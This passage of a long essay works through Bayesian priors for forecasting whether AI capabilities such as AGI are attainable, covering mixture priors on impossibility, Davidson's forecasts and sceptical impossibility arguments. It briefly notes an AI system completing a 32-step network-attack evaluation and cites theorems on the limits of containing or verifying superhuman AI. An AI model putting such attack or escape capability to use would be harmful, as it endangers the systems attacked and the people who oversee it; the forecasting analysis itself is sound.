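Under the log-uniform prior, failures also lower the probability of success much more than Davidson thought reasonable. A first-trial probability of 1/100 requires a lower limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and 50 failures then cut the probability of success on the next trial to about 1/4,900, far below the 1/600 that he found too low.

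Whether this is an overreaction depends on why the forecaster gave the first trial a 1% chance. Under the log-uniform prior, the 1% comes mainly from a small probability that the task is easy, and 50 failures nearly rule that out. Davidson's preferred priors put much more weight on tasks of moderate difficulty, where 50 failures in a row would often happen. They seem more natural for a project that experts regard as feasible but slow, while the log-uniform prior fits better when nobody knows whether success would take ten attempts or ten billion.

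Another advantage of the log-uniform prior over the uniform prior is that its forecasts depend less on how a forecaster divides time into trials. In another derivation, Jaynes considered events that happen at an unknown rate and two observers whose watches run at different speeds. If both are ignorant of the time scale, they should use the same prior, and only a density proportional to 1/rate is the same on both watches. Switching from years to months therefore makes little difference, provided the forecaster also divides the limit by 12. With 768 monthly failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 is still 1.2%.

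The advantage is smaller before any trials have happened. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ per year, the chance of success within the first year is 4.3% with yearly trials and 12% with monthly ones. These figures differ because θ can be as high as 1, and near-certain success every month is a much higher rate than near-certain success every year. They are still closer than the 50% and 92% that the uniform prior gives.

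Choosing ε is harder than choosing between yearly and monthly trials. With yearly trials, an ε of 10⁻⁴ means that even the hardest attainable capability would take about 10,000 years of research on average, and an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ means ten billion years. It is hard to see what evidence could favour one value over the other.

The limit also determines how much probability goes to capabilities that are out of reach in practice. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, four of the ten orders of magnitude lie below one in a million, so the forecaster starts with a 40% probability that θ is that small. At ε = 10⁻²⁰, the probability is 70%. A forecaster who chooses ε for technical convenience therefore takes a strong position on practical impossibility, perhaps without noticing. θ = 0 still has zero probability, so eventual success remains certain.

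### Life on other planets

Astrobiologists face a similar problem when they ask how readily life arises elsewhere. They know of one success, on Earth. But nobody could have asked the question on a planet where life never arose, so Earth's success is poor evidence about the chances on other planets.

Life appeared fairly early in Earth's history, which some people take as a sign that it starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2012) treated the origin of life as an event with a constant but unknown rate, and compared priors that were uniform in the rate, in its logarithm and in its reciprocal. They found that the conclusion depended more on the prior than on life's early start, which was compatible with life being very rare. The prior that was uniform in the rate favoured high values from the outset, much as Laplace's prior does for θ.

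Kipping and Lewis later derived the Haldane prior from a model of how technological civilisations fill the habitable places in a galaxy. In the model, civilisations arise at one rate and die out at another. When the two processes balance, the odds that a given place has a civilisation equal the birth rate divided by the death rate. Since nobody can bound either rate in advance, Kipping and Lewis gave the ratio a log-uniform prior.

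This spreads probability evenly over the log-odds, as in Jaynes's crowd, so the fraction of places with a civilisation has the Haldane prior. The galaxy should then be almost full or almost empty, and anything in between would require a coincidence.

Their derivation improves on the crowd in one way, because it starts from a physical process whose assumptions people can examine. A forecaster could use it for an AI capability only if the probability of success depended on a similar ratio whose scale was completely unknown. But Davidson's record of how long ambitious technologies took to develop is weak evidence about that scale.

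### Whether any distribution can express ignorance

Many statisticians have concluded that no probability distribution can describe a complete lack of knowledge. Every distribution implies definite probabilities for some claims, and someone who knows nothing has no basis for them. Even under the uniform prior, very low values of θ are unlikely, which is a substantial claim about a capability that nobody understands.

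The philosopher of science John Norton makes a version of this objection, arguing that precise probabilities require equally precise facts, and that without them the results may be mere artefacts of a method that doesn't suit the problem. He traces the difficulty to Laplace's calculation about the sunrise. The same objection applies to the log-uniform prior's 1.2% for AGI, because that figure reflects a limit that no known fact supports. Some people who accept the objection use a set of priors instead of one.

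Jaynes replied that rejecting the question because complete ignorance does not exist would be as absurd as rejecting Euclid's geometry because physical points do not exist. He considered ignorance an idealisation that a theory of inference needs, much as arithmetic needs zero. He agreed that the phrase "complete ignorance" is too vague on its own to determine a prior. It becomes precise once someone specifies which changes would leave the problem looking the same, as the new evidence did for the confused crowd.

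He also addressed the infinite total, arguing that real problems always come with some knowledge of scale, so the changes apply, and the prior needs to hold, only within a limited range. He suggested that the forecaster start with the Haldane prior and then add whatever information is available.

The reply persuaded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, at least in one report. According to BIPM (1980), earlier discussions usually found no well-defined prior for complete ignorance, but Jaynes had shown that one exists for an unknown rate and for an unknown success probability. Jaeger's *A Representation Theorem and Applications* later identified the only transformations of probability distributions that preserve certain elementary relationships, and used them to give a different justification for the Haldane prior.

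These results show that at least one precise definition of ignorance leads to the Haldane prior, but others lead to different priors. Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives equivalent priors however the unknown quantity is expressed, and arrived at the Jeffreys prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a prior that favours simple hypotheses without discarding any that fit the evidence. "Every trial fails" is about as simple as a hypothesis can be. Jaynes conceded that his method might not be the only way to define complete ignorance.

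Even if his definition is right, few forecasters are in the state it describes. Someone assessing self-replicating machinery knows that living cells exist and has read what Drexler and Smalley wrote about the chemistry. Someone assessing AGI knows that human brains perform the relevant tasks. Using the Haldane prior would mean ignoring this knowledge.

The derivation also has a gap at the point that matters for attainability. New evidence moves everyone in the crowd except those who are already certain. A person who puts the chance of success at exactly 0 has odds of zero, which stay zero when multiplied by the factor a. A person at exactly 1 doesn't move either. Jaynes's condition holds however many people are at either end, so it cannot determine how many there are.

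A finite crowd can meet the condition only if everyone in it is certain of either failure or success. Any split between the two groups meets it, whether 40% are certain of failure or 4%. The invariance argument therefore does not determine how much probability a forecaster should give to impossibility.

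## Giving impossibility a probability of its own

A forecaster who suspects that a capability is impossible can use a mixture prior, which puts a weight, w, on θ being exactly 0 and spreads the remaining 1 − w over positive values of θ. This remainder can follow the uniform prior, the log-uniform prior or any other proper distribution. The forecaster has to choose w, since Jaynes's invariance argument does not determine it.

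### The origin of the mixture

The idea came from a problem about scientific laws. In 1918 Broad showed that, under Laplace's uniform prior, a law about a finite population stays improbable until someone has examined nearly every member. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, quote Harold Jeffreys recalling that he found this result "preposterous" and that it started his work with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch.

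In 1921 Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed giving a general law a prior probability of its own, whatever the size of the population. A fairly small number of agreeing cases can then make the law probable. They also wrote Bayes' rule in terms of odds, which was new at the time, and Jaynes later applied that form to his crowd.

J. B. S. Haldane applied the principle in a worked calculation in a 1932 note. The weight in his first example had a factual basis in plant genetics. *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes about 11 times out of 12. If they do, exactly 50% of the offspring should show new combinations of the two traits. If the genes share a chromosome, the rate can be anything from 0 to 50%. Haldane therefore put a weight of 11/12 on exactly 50% and spread the other 1/12 evenly below it. He then supposed that 160 out of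 400 seedlings showed new combinations, which lowered the weight on exactly 50% from 92% to 2.8%.

He next considered things nobody had ever observed, such as a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture or a hydrogen atom with an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. He saw "good, but inconclusive, reasons" for believing that neither existed, and gave θ = 0 a positive probability. This time he had no chromosome count from which to calculate that probability, so he left it as an unknown.

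The hydrogen example was soon out of date. The Cambridge Philosophical Society heard Haldane's paper on 7 December 1931, and within weeks the American chemist Harold Urey and his colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01. Roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so ordinary samples had always contained it.

### Updating the weight

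If a capability is impossible, n failures in a row were certain. Let S(n) be the chance of n failures if success is possible, averaged over the spread of positive values of θ. By Bayes' rule, the weight on impossibility after n failures is

w / (w + (1 − w)S(n))

In Wrinch and Jeffreys's form, n failures multiply the odds of impossibility by 1/S(n), where S(n) is the probability that an attainable capability would still be absent after those failures. If that probability is one in four, the odds of impossibility become four times as high.

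Under the uniform prior, S(n) is 1/(n + 1). A forecaster who starts with w = 1/2 therefore has a weight of (n + 1)/(n + 2) on impossibility after n failures, which leaves a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the capability is attainable. If it is attainable, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance that the next trial succeeds:

1 / (n + 2)²

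| Failures so far | Next trial succeeds, uniform prior | Next trial succeeds, half the prior on impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 144 |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 10,404 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | about 1 in a million |

The chance of success on the next trial falls as 1/n² because each failure is evidence both that the capability is impossible and that it is hard if possible. Haldane thought this a more reasonable estimate than the usual one. After ten failures, the uniform prior gives an even chance of a success in the next eleven trials, while this mixture gives 1 in 24. The chance of a success at any time in the future is 100% under the uniform prior and 8.3% under the mixture.

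For any weight w on impossibility, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is (1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1)). Wagenmakers and colleagues note that Haldane's version has 1 in the numerator instead of 1 − w, and suspect a misprint. His version gives success a positive probability even when impossibility is certain (w = 1).

A year later Jeffreys proposed a similar rule for finite populations, with a third of the prior on "none", a third on "all" and a third on everything in between. In Jaynes's chemist example, once one sample from a large jar has dissolved, this rule gives about a 67% chance that the next 1,000 all dissolve, compared with 0.2% under the uniform prior. Jaynes wanted the Haldane prior to produce this kind of confidence, and Jeffreys's rule produces it with a prior that has a finite total.

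### Why the weight has to change

Working through an example convinced Davidson that a forecaster has to update the probability of impossibility. He had initially thought that updating it was optional.

Alex has a red button. He gives a 50% probability to the button being unable to make a sound, and a 50% probability to each press having an even chance of making one. He therefore puts the chance of a sound on the first press at 25%. If he never revises the two probabilities, he will give the same 25% for the second and third presses, even if the earlier ones were silent. Those figures imply a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But Alex also believes there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound, so the chance of hearing one cannot exceed 50%. Anyone who noticed this inconsistency could offer him a set of bets that together guaranteed him a loss.

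Updating removes the contradiction. One silent press raises the probability that no sound is possible to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. The chance of a sound becomes 25% on the first press, 17% on the second and 10% on the third, if the earlier ones were silent. The chance of at least one sound in three presses is 44%. A yearly AI forecast with a fixed allowance for impossibility has the same flaw as Alex's.

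### A 20% weight and 64 failures

Davidson tested how much giving impossibility its own probability would change his AGI forecast. He put 20% on "AGI is impossible" and the other 80% on one of his usual priors, which used one virtual success and counted each calendar year since 1956 as a trial.

The chance of 64 failures under such a prior is easy to work out. With one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures, the first trial fails with probability (N − 1)/N, the second with probability N/(N + 1), and the third with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2). When these fractions are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

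S(n) = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + n)

If the first-trial probability is 1/300, S(64) is 299/363, or 0.82. The weight on impossibility therefore rises from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), which is 23%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is attainable | Weight on impossibility after them | Chance of AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight | Chance by 2036, no weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
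| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/200 | 76% | 25% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 23% | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

If the forecast assigns some probability to AGI being impossible, raising the first-trial probability raises the forecast at first and then lowers it. Without that assignment, the forecast would always rise. Someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 expects AGI to arrive within 64 years with 88% probability, if it is attainable, so its failure to arrive makes impossibility much more likely. Someone who starts at 1/1000 expects only a 6% chance of success by then, so the same failure barely changes the probability that AGI is impossible.

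Under these assumptions, the forecast peaks at 8.2%, when the first-trial probability is 1/33. With an initial weight of 50%, the highest possible forecast is 3.8%. The initial weight therefore sets a maximum for the near-term forecast, however easy the forecaster thinks AGI would be if it were attainable.

The uniform prior is the extreme case. In an online discussion of his forecast, Davidson said that combining it with a 20% weight on impossibility would raise that weight to 92% by 2020 and give a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. These figures are slightly off. Under the uniform prior, S(64) is 1/65, so the weight rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/65), or about 94%. Multiplying the remaining 5.8% by Laplace's 20% gives a forecast of about 1.1%. The correction slightly strengthens his point, since starting at 1/100 gives a forecast more than five times as high as starting at 1/2.

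Davidson found the largest jumps in the weight on impossibility implausible, and counted them heavily against starting at 1/20 or higher and slightly against starting anywhere above 1/100. This is reasonable for AGI if there are separate grounds for thinking it attainable. But it would be a poor argument for a capability without such grounds, because a long run of failures should make a forecaster who expected quick success seriously doubt that success is possible.

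The table may also exaggerate the effect of the weight, as Davidson acknowledges, because it leaves the first-trial probability unchanged. Suppose a forecaster starts with an overall 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years. Without a weight on impossibility, this requires a first-trial probability of 1/301. With a 20% weight, AGI must have a 31% chance if it is attainable, which raises the first-trial probability to 1/221. The weight then lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.0%. It mainly affects the distant future, lowering the chance that AGI ever arrives from 100% to 76%.

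### Impossible, rare or too expensive so far

A long run of failures can have causes other than impossibility. Broad (1944), in *Hr. Von Wright on the Logic of Induction*, compared two bags of counters. One contains only white counters. The other contains an enormous number of counters, a very few of which are not white. The contents of the first bag guarantee that every draw will be white, while any draw from the second might be an exception. But someone could draw from either bag for years and see only white counters.

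The spread determines how a mixture divides its probability between impossibility and extreme rarity. With a 20% weight on impossibility and a uniform spread, the prior probability that θ is positive but below 1 in 1,000 is 0.08%. Impossibility is therefore initially 250 times as likely as extreme rarity, and observing failures does little to change that ratio because they are likely under both explanations. With a log-uniform spread whose lower limit is 10⁻¹⁰, the same range of θ has a prior probability of 56%.

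| Spread of the other 80% | Weight on impossibility after 64 failures |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 94% |
| Jeffreys | 78% |
| Log-uniform, lower limit 10⁻¹⁰ | 24% |

The 94% therefore comes mostly from the uniform spread, which gives almost no probability to capabilities that are attainable but very hard. Haldane's 1/n² also comes from the uniform spread. With a log-uniform spread, the failures leave most of the probability on values of θ too small to have produced a success yet.

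Wagenmakers and colleagues also note that if θ is the long-run frequency of success, it can be 0 even though successes occur. A sequence that succeeds only on prime-numbered trials contains infinitely many successes, but their share of all trials shrinks towards zero. One success is enough to make an AI capability attainable, so the weight should go on the claim that no trial can succeed, rather than on θ = 0.

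A capability may also require far more resources than anyone has had. Davidson considers the hypothesis that AGI might take as much computation as animal nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution, which his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated at 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the largest AI system of 2020 by this measure, took about 3 × 10²³ to train. If AGI needed anything close to the evolutionary figure, every attempt up to 2020 was bound to fail, just as if AGI were impossible. But AGI could still be attainable, because Davidson's definition limits only the cost of using the programs, not the cost of developing them.

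The next table separates the two explanations. The priors are invented, and the third row uses an assumed 80% chance that a capability attainable with existing resources would have appeared by now.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the failures | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 20% | 1 | 33% |
| Attainable, but only with far more resources | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| Attainable with the resources used so far | 50% | 0.2 | 17% |

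The failures raise the probability of impossibility to 33%. They would raise it to 56% if the middle row were removed and its 30% moved to the last row. With the middle row included, further failures at the same level of resources can't push the probability above 40%, because they leave the odds between the first two hypotheses at 2 to 3. Distinguishing between those hypotheses requires trials with greater resources or another kind of evidence.

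Forecasters do not always separate impossibility from extreme difficulty. Davidson wanted to give some probability to AGI requiring so many independent breakthroughs that a century of effort had a negligible chance of producing it, and he did so by increasing his weight on "AGI is impossible". This makes little difference to a forecast to 2036, since AGI would not arrive by then in either case. But his 10 to 20% partly reflects the probability of extreme difficulty, so it is not his probability that AGI is unattainable.

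### Starting the count later

If researchers lacked the resources to succeed until recently, the earlier years were not real trials. A forecaster can allow for this by starting the count later. Davidson's main alternative to 1956 is 2000, which leaves 20 failures by the end of 2020 instead of 64. With calendar-year trials and a 20% initial weight, the change has these effects:

| First-trial probability | Weight in 2020, counting from 1956 | Weight in 2020, counting from 2000 | Chance by 2036, counting from 1956 | Chance by 2036, counting from 2000 |
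|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 84% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 45% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 23% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 21% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The starting date hardly affects the forecast at 1/300, because the failures were always to be expected, but at 1/10 a later date more than triples it. Arguing that serious attempts began recently therefore helps optimists about AGI the most.

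Davidson found the same pattern with other kinds of trial. In a version based on researcher-years, with a high estimate of the field's growth rate, the weight rose from 20% to 33% when the count began in 1956 and to 25% when it began in 2000. The chances of AGI by 2036 were 7.3% and 12% respectively. In another version, the count began only when a developer had used as much computation as it would take to run a human brain for two weeks. This had happened so recently that the weight rose only to 22%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 17%.

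A late start is easy to abuse, because anyone who believes a capability is attainable can explain away a run of failures by saying that the real attempts have only just begun. The argument has some force if the threshold for a real attempt comes from evidence about what the task requires, and if the forecaster would have named the same threshold before seeing the failures.

### What cure models teach

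Medical statisticians have a similar problem with patients who have been treated for cancer. Some will never relapse and others have not relapsed yet, and a doctor may be unable to tell the two groups apart. A mixture cure model assumes that a fraction c of the patients are cured and that the others relapse over time. If S(t) is the share of uncured patients still well after t years, then the share of all patients still well is

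c + (1 − c)S(t)

For a patient who is still well after t years, the probability of being cured is c/(c + (1 − c)S(t)). This is the formula for updating the weight on impossibility, with the cured fraction c in place of w.

Statisticians estimate c from the level at which the curve flattens. Suppose that 60 patients out of 100 relapse within three years, and the other 40 stay well for ten more. If late relapses are rare for this disease, about 40% of the patients were probably cured. If the study had ended after one year, while patients were still relapsing every month, its data would have been consistent with a cured fraction of 40%, 10%, or zero. The estimate would then have depended on the shape assumed for S(t) after the first year. A longer study helps, but even a ten-year plateau cannot rule out a slow form of the disease that returns after twenty years.

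A forecaster of a single AI capability is in a worse position, with only one case and no survival curve, so information about timing has to come from other technologies. Davidson's 11 ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded. They therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of impossibility, just as a study that enrolled only patients who had relapsed can't be used to estimate a cure rate.

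They do give some idea of how long to wait before drawing conclusions. If an attainable AGI were typical of that class, the probability S(64) that it would still be absent after 64 years would be at least 0.5. In that case, 64 years of failure could raise a 20% prior probability of impossibility to 33% at most. Researchers have hardly begun to test some other capabilities, such as designing self-replicating machinery, so the absence of those capabilities is still little evidence that they are impossible.

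### Cromwell's rule

The update formula does not change a weight of exactly 0 or 1, whatever the value of S(n). The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against assigning either value to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

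Every proper beta prior breaks the rule by giving impossibility a probability of 0. A probability of 1 is worse, because failures leave it at 1 and a success leaves Bayes' theorem undefined, since it would require dividing by zero. Haldane gave a probability below 1 to there being no hydrogen atom of atomic weight 2, so his formula still worked after Urey discovered one.

Lindley thought that even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese deserved a little probability, perhaps one in a million, so that astronauts returning with samples could change people's minds. If impossibility gets a weight of one in a million and the rest is spread uniformly over possible success rates, a million failures would raise that weight to about 50%, but 64 failures would raise it only to 65 in a million. For a capability with a short record, such a small weight satisfies Cromwell's rule but barely changes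 the forecast.

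## Reasons for thinking a capability possible or impossible

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how failed attempts should change the probability that a capability is impossible, but they still need a starting probability. That has to come from arguments about the capability itself, such as what nature already does and what physics and mathematics rule out.

### What brains prove

The best evidence that something is possible is an example of it. The human brain is a physical object, so physics must allow a physical object to perform every cognitive task that people perform. It runs on about 20 watts, so the running costs need not be high. The brain therefore comes close to meeting Davidson's definition of AGI, including its limit on cost.

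Getting from "a brain can do it" to "an AI system can do it" takes two steps. First, a machine must be able to reproduce whatever matters in the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose doubts that digital computers can do this, based on Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. But Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, though not one that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. If Penrose is right, digital computers can't reproduce what matters in the brain, but a machine that uses the same physics as the brain might, so AGI could still be attainable.

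Second, somebody has to find the design. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that no feasible amount of computing is enough. Suppose producing a physical system with human-level language is intractable. Humans are such systems, and they arose on Earth, so either the problem is easier than it seems or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds the first explanation much easier to believe, even though it would require P = NP. This is the claim, which most computer scientists reject, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

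He concedes that the second explanation is consistent because, as with the origin of life, only people on the lucky planets exist to ask the question. Evolution's success shows that the design exists but is weaker evidence about how hard the design is to find.

Brains are an existence proof for abilities that organisms have, but they are much weaker evidence about abilities that no organism has. For example, nobody has ever designed self-replicating molecular machinery by thought alone, or been able to talk an arbitrary stranger into an arbitrary act.

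The argument extends a little further than that, because computers can run many copies of a program. A thousand copies of a human-level AI researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 10,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year. If human scientists would eventually design the molecular machinery, a large enough group of human-level AI systems with the same laboratories would too. A forecaster might think there is a 90% chance that human-level AI is attainable and, if it is, a 60% chance that human scientists would eventually produce the design. That forecaster should then give at least a 54% chance that an AI system could produce it. This reasoning does not show that AI could do it quickly or without the laboratories.

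### Physical limits on computation

Physics also sets limits that no design can get around. The best known is Rolf Landauer's result that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. An arithmetic operation erases many bits, perhaps a thousand, so the chip uses roughly 200,000 times the energy Landauer's principle requires.

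Even this minimum applies only to computers that erase information. An operation such as NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information and in principle needs no heat. The physicist Seth Lloyd uses this point in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* to explain why John von Neumann was wrong to speculate in the 1950s that every logical operation must release heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps like NOT. Real machines make errors, though, and correcting them means erasing bits.

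A second limit concerns speed. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that quantum mechanics caps the rate at which matter can process information, at about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Later physicists criticised his derivation, partly for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd used a sounder result, that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move from one state to another fully distinguishable one, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

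2E / πħ

operations a second. Converting a whole kilogram into energy gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, which is four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Such a computer is not a realistic prospect. Lloyd calculated that its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and that removing its errors could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100, which weighs a kilogram or two, falls about 22 orders of magnitude short of this limit, even if each of its arithmetic operations counts as a thousand of Lloyd's elementary ones.

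These limits do rule out some things. A protein 200 amino acids long, which is shorter than average, can have any of 20²⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁶⁰. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's absolute limit since the Big Bang, would have performed about 10⁹³ operations, so no AI system will find the best protein by checking them all. A quantum search would need only about the square root of the number of steps, but that is still 10¹³⁰, far more than this computer could have performed.

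Physical limits rule out checking every possible protein, but evolution found useful proteins without doing so, and so do the programs that biochemists now use to design new ones. Similarly, a code-breaker who cannot try every key may still find a flaw in the software or trick someone into revealing the key. Physical limits therefore justify a high weight on impossibility only when the definition of the capability requires exhaustive search or a guaranteed answer in every case.

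### The intractability theorem

Mathematical arguments could rule out more, because they apply to every machine of a given kind. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious recent one. It claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable, even with perfect data and a free choice of learning method.

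They set the engineer a task that sounds modest. She can draw as many samples as she wants from a distribution D, and each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour that a human might show in it. Let B be the set of all behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that would be appropriate in situation s. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

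The fraction is the expected score of random guessing, so A only has to beat guessing by a margin ε. The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of their size. The engineer may also fail most of the time, because the definition requires only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already believe to be intractable. The solver gets samples of inputs paired with answers of 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. An engineer with a fast method for the learning task could run it on the samples and test the program it produced. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if the method kept failing, the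 second would. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, the learning task has none either.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the logic but objects that the meaning of D changes. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof therefore shows that no method can efficiently learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people playing chess mostly make legal moves.

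He tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with other things a computer might learn. The proof uses no facts about human cognition, so it would work equally well for the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of images on which neural networks succeeded in 2012. It would also "prove" that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The proof might be repairable. Its defenders could argue that human behaviour includes hard cases because people can carry out almost any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, and if they use pen and paper, their written steps make the algorithm much easier to learn. Some human outputs are unlearnable, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key, but predicting those is not what anyone means by AGI.

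A repaired proof would also have to account for the fact that every learning method favours some patterns over others, and that a method suited to human behaviour might succeed where a general one fails. Nobody knows whether such a method exists for AGI. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved that AGI is tractable.

Even if the theorem were fully repaired, it would not show that AGI is impossible, because an intractable problem is still solvable in principle. The distinction between intractable and impossible might not matter for a practical forecast, though. The theorem also covers only learning from samples of behaviour, not other routes to AGI such as copying a brain's structure.

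Most importantly, it concerns systems that behave like humans across the whole range of human situations. A system can break into computer networks without behaving like a human in every other situation. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack, so that capability is attainable even if human cognition as a whole is not learnable.

Other sceptical arguments are even narrower. Guerzhoy classified objections to language models by the type of limit they invoke, and found that surprisingly many depend on a claim about learning. Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that intelligence requires an internal model of how the world works and that language models lack one. Large enough networks can represent such a model, so the issue is whether they can learn it from text. If they can't, another kind of AI system still might, and LeCun has proposed designs for one. An argument like this can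 justify forecasting that a capability will arrive later, but not assigning a higher probability that it is impossible.

Some formal results even give reason for more concern. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists theorems and arguments from across the field, many of which concern limits on people's ability to predict an AI system, contain it, or verify that it is safe. A theorem that nobody can reliably contain a superhuman system would not reassure someone worried about building one.

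### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible. Their first premise is that human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. Their second is that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run on a computer.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Landgrebe and Smith point out that complex systems exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on context, and change their own parts and rules over time. Their past behaviour is therefore not a fair sample of their future behaviour, and a machine that learns from past data has nothing stable to learn. Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers do well where the rules are fixed, as in board games, and give open-ended conversation as a leading example of what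 machines will not master.

The premise is plausible if "model" means "predict". No computer can predict the weather on a given day next year, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. But a simulated atmosphere still produces realistic storms. Similarly, nobody could predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but an AI system only has to say something sensible. It needs to do the same kind of thing as a brain without accurately modeling any brain.

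The book came out a few months before ChatGPT. Language models have since become fluent in conversation on almost any subject. This is some evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's argument but doesn't refute it, because they require more than fluency.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out even less than the intractability theorem if the concern is danger rather than human likeness. Computer networks are engineered systems with mostly stable rules, where they expect machines to do well. Their argument is stronger against capabilities that depend on steering people or societies over many years. But politicians and generals cannot predict societies either, and some have still done enormous damage.

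### A capability whose physics is in dispute

The disagreement over self-replicating molecular machinery is about the laws of chemistry. Smalley's first objection, in 2001, was that a machine could not place atoms one at a time because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. A chemical reaction involves a dozen or so nearby atoms, and a machine that controlled each of them would need more fingers than there is room for. The atoms it picked up would also bond to the fingers and not come off.

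Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that cells manage without them. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, adds amino acids one by one in the order a strand of RNA specifies, and gets only about one in several thousand wrong. Smalley in effect answered this example with his later point about enzymes and water, which implies that biology's success does not carry over to dry machines.

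The dispute is therefore about how much an existence proof establishes. Living cells show that physics permits self-replicating systems, but nature has no example of a factory that works without water and makes diamond.

At the request of Congress, the National Research Council reviewed whether this kind of manufacturing was feasible. The Council's 2006 report concluded that theorists could do the calculations, but that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such a system could perform, how often it would make errors, or how fast and efficient it would be. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The report gives a forecaster little reason to move the probability that the technology is feasible far towards 0 or 1.

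Smalley's argument would also rule out only one dangerous technology, Drexler's factories. Viruses and bacteria replicate in water and have killed millions of people, and nothing Smalley said about chemistry makes an engineered pathogen harder to design. A forecaster worried that an AI system could use molecular design to cause a catastrophe should therefore give impossibility much less weight than someone forecasting Drexler's factories.

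### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Even an argument that seems conclusive may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the event in question and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

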